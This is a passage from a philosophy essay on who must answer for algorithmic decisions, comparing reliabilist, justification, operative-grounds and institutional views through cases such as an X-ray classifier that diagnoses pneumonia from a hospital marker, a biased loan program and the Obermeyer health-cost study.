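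No medical theory links a marker to pneumonia, so there is no evidence connecting the marker rule with medical knowledge. The strongest version of reliabilism would therefore count against the rule, even though the rule is right 85% of the time. But someone first has to discover that the classifier uses the marker, so this version still needs evidence about operative grounds. It may need much less evidence than explaining every patient's result would require, since one good audit of the classifier could be enough.

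It is also unclear which cases to count. The reliability of a process is

number of true outputs / total number of outputs,

and for the marker rule this is 85% over both hospitals, 80% at A, and 0% for sick patients at B. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* argues for small ranges, which would bring B's missed patients to light. But ranges can also be too small. For people at A who have pneumonia, the marker rule is right every time. Nobody could use that figure to support the patient's diagnosis, since they would already have to know that she had pneumonia. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one place only, and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose outputs matched the best judgment of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark only some of the time.

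Even a reliable output may not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma call justified belief in a result "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on it. In their example, an algorithm detects that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because of the side effects, and both groups could say they put safety first. Similarly, an accurate prediction that the woman will default doesn't establish that the bank may use her ethnic group to make that prediction.

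### Justification

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust an algorithm that is reliable and justifiable even if they can't understand it. They also doubt that the usual explanation tools reveal why an algorithm made its decision. To explain a refused loan, for example, the tool LIME fits a simple linear model to the algorithm's decisions on similar applicants. Because that model fits only those cases, two applicants may get different explanations from the same algorithm. Babic and colleagues prefer the approach of an appeal court, which checks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without asking what really moved the judge.

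Supporters of this view use the example of Dave, who has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would cause mouth ulcers and take away his appetite. His doctor, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy, while a program recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group. Dave comes from a culture in which food is central, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy it with his community, so palliative care is better for him. Susan might reject this good advice if she learned only that the program had used his ethnicity, but she would realise what she had overlooked if she learned what chemotherapy would do to his meals.

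This is a strong case for telling people why a decision is correct, but it works because the fact about food is true of Dave. The program might have given the same recommendation and justification to a man of the same background who didn't care about food, so Susan still has to ask Dave whether he does.

Supporters also have a reply to reliabilism. Suppose one program is right 99% of the time, and another is right 80% of the time but gives an argument for each answer. If they disagree, a good argument from the second program could show that this is one of the 1% of cases the first gets wrong, so the more reliable program is not always the obvious one to follow.

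Suppose the two programs answer yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. The 99% program is right and the 80% program wrong in 0.99 × 0.20 = 19.8% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8%. When they disagree, the 99% program is right about 96% of the time. Suppose also that Susan switches to the 80% program's answer whenever its argument convinces her, and that sound arguments always do. Her switches will be right more often than wrong only if unsound arguments convince her less than about 4% of the time. The reply is correct in principle, but few readers are likely to be that good at spotting a bad argument, especially one by a language model that writes fluently whether or not it is right.

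A justification can also be reasonable for each person and still hide unequal treatment. Suppose a bank's program refuses a Black applicant with a credit score of 680 and cites a minimum of 720, but approves white applicants with similar finances if they score above 660. Either minimum would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone. Supporters of justification acknowledge this problem and propose regular audits to check that the stated reasons are consistent. Such audits could detect the unequal treatment, but the auditor would need more than a sound justification of one decision and would have to examine how the bank treats other applicants.

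Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent program that allocates donated organs fairly, except that it reduces the chances of patients who drive red sports cars. They conclude that understanding a program isn't enough to make someone trust it, since anyone who understood this one would trust it less. They are right, but the example also supports the other side, because people who knew only that the allocations were usually fair would go on trusting the program when they shouldn't.

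### Operative grounds

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that people who act on a program's advice often need to know what led to it. In their example, Herbert, a hiring manager, rejects April, a Black woman, on the advice of a biased program. The program is accredited, so he has good reason to think it is fair. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't morally responsible for the discrimination. An explanation could have changed that. Even if it mentioned only her university, hobbies and postcode, he might have noticed that these indicated her race.

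Herbert's position is worse when he disagrees with the program's ranking. Suppose he thinks April is one of the best three candidates and the program ranks her lower. The program may be biased, or its ranking may reflect something he missed, such as a tendency for people with her qualifications to leave quickly for better jobs. He can't tell which without knowing why it ranked her lower, so it would be arbitrary to follow either the program or his own judgment. And if he follows the program only when its ranking matches his own, there is little point in having it.

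April's case is about a bad decision, but the argument also applies to good ones. A doctor at hospital A who notices a faint shadow and then reads the output "pneumonia" will probably take it as confirmation. If she knew that the output was based on the marker, she would know that it was not evidence about this lung. Her diagnosis is correct either way, but without the explanation she is more confident than her evidence warrants.

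In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) discuss a doctor who relies on an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, and the prediction may be true. But Schmidt and colleagues argue that the doctor doesn't know it is true, because from the doctor's perspective the belief could easily have been false, and knowledge is incompatible with that sort of luck.

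The marker rule seems to fit this description, since 200 healthy people at hospital A got the same diagnosis as the patient. But a classifier that uses the lungs and is right 80% of the time also produces beliefs that could easily have been false, so the test doesn't single out bad grounds. Editing the patient's X-ray to show clear lungs is a better test of the grounds, because the marker rule would still give the same diagnosis.

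Other philosophers start from what explanations do for the people whom decisions affect. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases the right on people's interest in being able to stand up for themselves within institutions they can't easily avoid. On this account, they need to know how the rules led to a decision and what justifies the rules. People who want to challenge a decision need this information most, but it also matters to a patient with a correct diagnosis, who still has to decide whether to accept the treatment.

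Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations can help people judge whether a system is fair and protect their own interests, but doubts that there is a right to them. An explanation should at least identify something that made a difference to the decision, but often this isn't enough. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her mortgage because she lacked a long history of loans, she may still want to know why that history matters. It could be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it could merely correlate with wealth, which would be a less fair basis for the decision. To settle this, the bank has to give a reason, and Taylor thinks an automated system may not have any. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes.

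Checking outcomes would expose the marker rule at hospital B, where it misses every sick patient. It would be much less useful at a hospital where the marker always gave the right answer, and an auditor who looked only at accuracy would approve the loan program. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve all the purposes of explanation. The machine's lack of reasons may also matter less than it seems, because an auditor can show that loan history affected the decision and the bank's staff can explain why they allow that.

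Binns proposes a standard for what the staff may say by applying public reason to algorithms. Public reason is the idea in political philosophy that rules need a justification that all reasonable people could accept despite their other disagreements. Binns suggests that a decision-maker who can say only that a neural network produced the output may fail this standard by default. Citing the marker fails too, because nobody could reasonably accept it as evidence about a lung. Gender is a more disputable ground for an insurer. Women may on average drive more responsibly than men, but being a woman doesn't cause it, and people can reasonably disagree about whether an insurer needs a cause or only a correlation.

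Public reason also limits what people can justifiably complain about. Binns imagines a program that chooses tenants without the preference landlords used to give members of one religion. Those members may find housing harder to get than before, but their religion was never an acceptable reason to give them an advantage.

### The institution

The doctor who treated the patient at A may have done nothing wrong. She believed the program examined lungs, and she had no practical way to check. Any failure may have happened earlier, when the hospital began using the program without finding out what it relied on.

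Schmidt and Blatt (2026) support this approach in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*. They accept much of computational reliabilism, but argue that people who want to act on a computer's results need a justification available to them. This typically requires an institution that divides the work of checking among its members. A doctor can't audit a neural network between patients, but a hospital can have someone do it and tell her the result.

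Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes among liability for one's actions, the duty to take care of something, and the duty to justify one's conduct. According to Buddeberg, the debate about AI has concentrated on liability and, to some extent, justification. Under the duty of care, a hospital that never checks its thermometers has neglected its patients, even if every reading happens to be right and no one is harmed.

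Baum and colleagues object that developers and institutions may not be to blame for a bad output if nobody could have foreseen it, or if the system does so much better than people overall that using it was the best choice. This objection is persuasive for rare and strange errors, but much less so for the marker, because Zech and colleagues warned about hospital-specific shortcuts in chest X-rays in 2018, and swapping the markers on a few images takes little effort.

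If we blame the institution, the verdict depends on how careful it was, and the quality of the program's grounds matters only as something it should have checked. A hospital that never tested its program has failed even if the program turns out to examine the lungs, while one that tested carefully and missed an obscure shortcut has not. That seems right for blame, but a careful hospital that later discovers a shortcut still has to fix it.

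### The four cases compared

The table shows whether an accountability failure occurred under each view. It presents each view as sufficient to settle the question, although Durán and Jongsma would not treat reliability as sufficient.

| Case | Reliability | Justification | Operative grounds | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, right diagnosis | No, if the program is reliable over a suitable range of cases | No, if someone can point to the fluid | Yes | Yes, if the hospital never tested for it |
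| Portable X-ray, right warning | No | No, if someone can show that the man is in danger | Depends on whether the proxy is an acceptable ground | Yes, if the hospital never tested for it |
| Loan, forbidden feature | No | No, if her finances justify the refusal and the bank treats everyone alike | Yes | Yes, if the bank did not take care to exclude it |
| Shadow, wrong diagnosis | No | No, if the evidence supported the diagnosis at the time | No | No, if the hospital tested the program and corrects the mistake |

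The views largely agree about the shadow. A wrong result doesn't by itself show that anyone failed to answer for a decision, so a right result presumably doesn't rule out such a failure.

They disagree about the marker because they have different conduct in mind. The fluid is enough if the hospital has to answer only for the treatment, but not if it also has to answer for using the program, because the fluid would not justify using the same program on the next patient. The broader requirement seems right, because the hospital chose the program for all its patients, and no individual doctor could have made or reversed that choice.

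The loan is the hardest case for those who think justification is enough. They can reply that only the banker's standard matters, so if she checks every application and refuses everyone below the same credit score, the procedure is fair whatever the program did. This works if the banker really makes the decision, but not if she checks only the applications that the program flags, because then the woman's ethnic group has affected whether her application is checked. Some philosophers go further and argue that a bank may fairly use race if it really helps predict repayment, and that any remaining unfairness lies in the outcome. The law in this case forbids that because, much as in the pension case, the woman is entitled to a decision about her own finances.

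The portable X-ray is a harder case to judge than the marker. Doctors chose the portable machine because the man was in danger, though the machine itself doesn't endanger him. A hospital can reasonably use such a proxy if it knows the model relies on it, tells its doctors, and keeps checking that the proxy still indicates which patients are in danger.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes what can happen without that last check. American health systems chose patients for extra care using a program that predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Race was not among the inputs, and the cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. At the score above which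 the program automatically put patients forward, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Finding the problem in this case required both knowing the grounds for the program's decisions and comparing spending with illness. Supporters of justification point out that the right comparison depends on the program's purpose, since a program meant to find the patients who would benefit most might need a different measure from one meant to find the sickest. When the researchers and the developer changed the program to predict a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%.

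A very sick white patient whom the original program selected got the care she needed, so that decision was correct and she has no complaint. An equally sick Black patient whom the same rule passed over does have one. The marker rule similarly diagnosed the patient at A correctly but missed 100 sick people at B.

### Which grounds people accept

If grounds have to be acceptable to reasonable people, it helps to know which grounds people accept. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people about features that a program might use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. They asked whether each feature was fair to use. They also asked about eight properties of the feature, including whether it was relevant, reliable or private, and whether the defendant had chosen it. The researchers could predict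 a person's judgment of fairness from their views on the eight properties with more than 85% accuracy.

People therefore object to features for many reasons besides discrimination. Respondents also disagreed considerably about which features were fair. In a follow-up, *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that answers varied with people's political views and personal experience of bail decisions. In *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, Michelle Albach and James Wright (2021) asked similar questions about other kinds of decision and found that fairness judgments depended especially heavily on whether people believed a feature improved accuracy. Many people may therefore be more sympathetic to reliabilism than its critics are.

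In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu found that people rated a program as fairer when its decision favoured them. The decision affected their ratings more than being told that the program was very biased against particular groups. The patient at A would probably be content with a program that diagnosed her correctly, so complaints are a poor way to discover shortcuts that produce right answers.

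A hospital or a bank can use surveys to learn which grounds it will have trouble defending and where it needs to explain itself better. Surveys can't establish whether a program uses a feature or whether the feature is relevant to the question. They also can't settle what a bank owes to a minority, because most people might accept a feature that does them no harm. Public reason concerns what people could reasonably accept, which can't be read off a survey of what they do accept.

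### One patient and everyone else

The marker rule is a defect in the system, whichever patient exposed it. The hospital should stop using the program, or have the developer retrain it and then test it again with the markers swapped. It is less clear that the hospital wronged the patient at A in particular. It took a chance with her diagnosis, like a driver who closes his eyes at a crossing and hits nobody, but every patient the program diagnosed could make the same complaint.

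She does have a claim to a true explanation. If she asks, the hospital should tell her that the program relied on the marker and that her X-ray nevertheless shows fluid. Knowing both lets her see that she needed the treatment and how much the program contributed. If the hospital told her that the program had found the fluid, it would be giving a false account of its own conduct, however good her treatment was. She doesn't need a new decision once a radiologist has confirmed the diagnosis.

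The woman who applied for the loan has a stronger complaint. The bank wronged her by holding her ethnic group against her, even though she would have defaulted. It owes her a new decision that ignores her ethnic group. The bank may well refuse her again, as the SEC did with the managers in *Chenery*, but it would have to base the refusal on her income and debts. It also has to repair the program, since other applicants from her ethnic group face the same treatment.

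The patient with the shadow needs a new diagnosis as soon as anyone suspects the mistake, and an explanation of what went wrong. One such error doesn't call for repair, although a series of similar ones might. The case of the man with the portable X-ray calls for neither a new decision nor a repair, but his doctor should know what triggered the warning. She already knows that he was too unstable to move and might otherwise count that fact twice.

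If an audit of the patient's correct diagnosis reveals the marker rule, repair should also include having radiologists re-examine the X-rays of everyone else the program assessed. They would find the healthy people who were treated at A and the people at B whose pneumonia went untreated. The people at B had no reason to ask for an explanation because the program had classified them as healthy.
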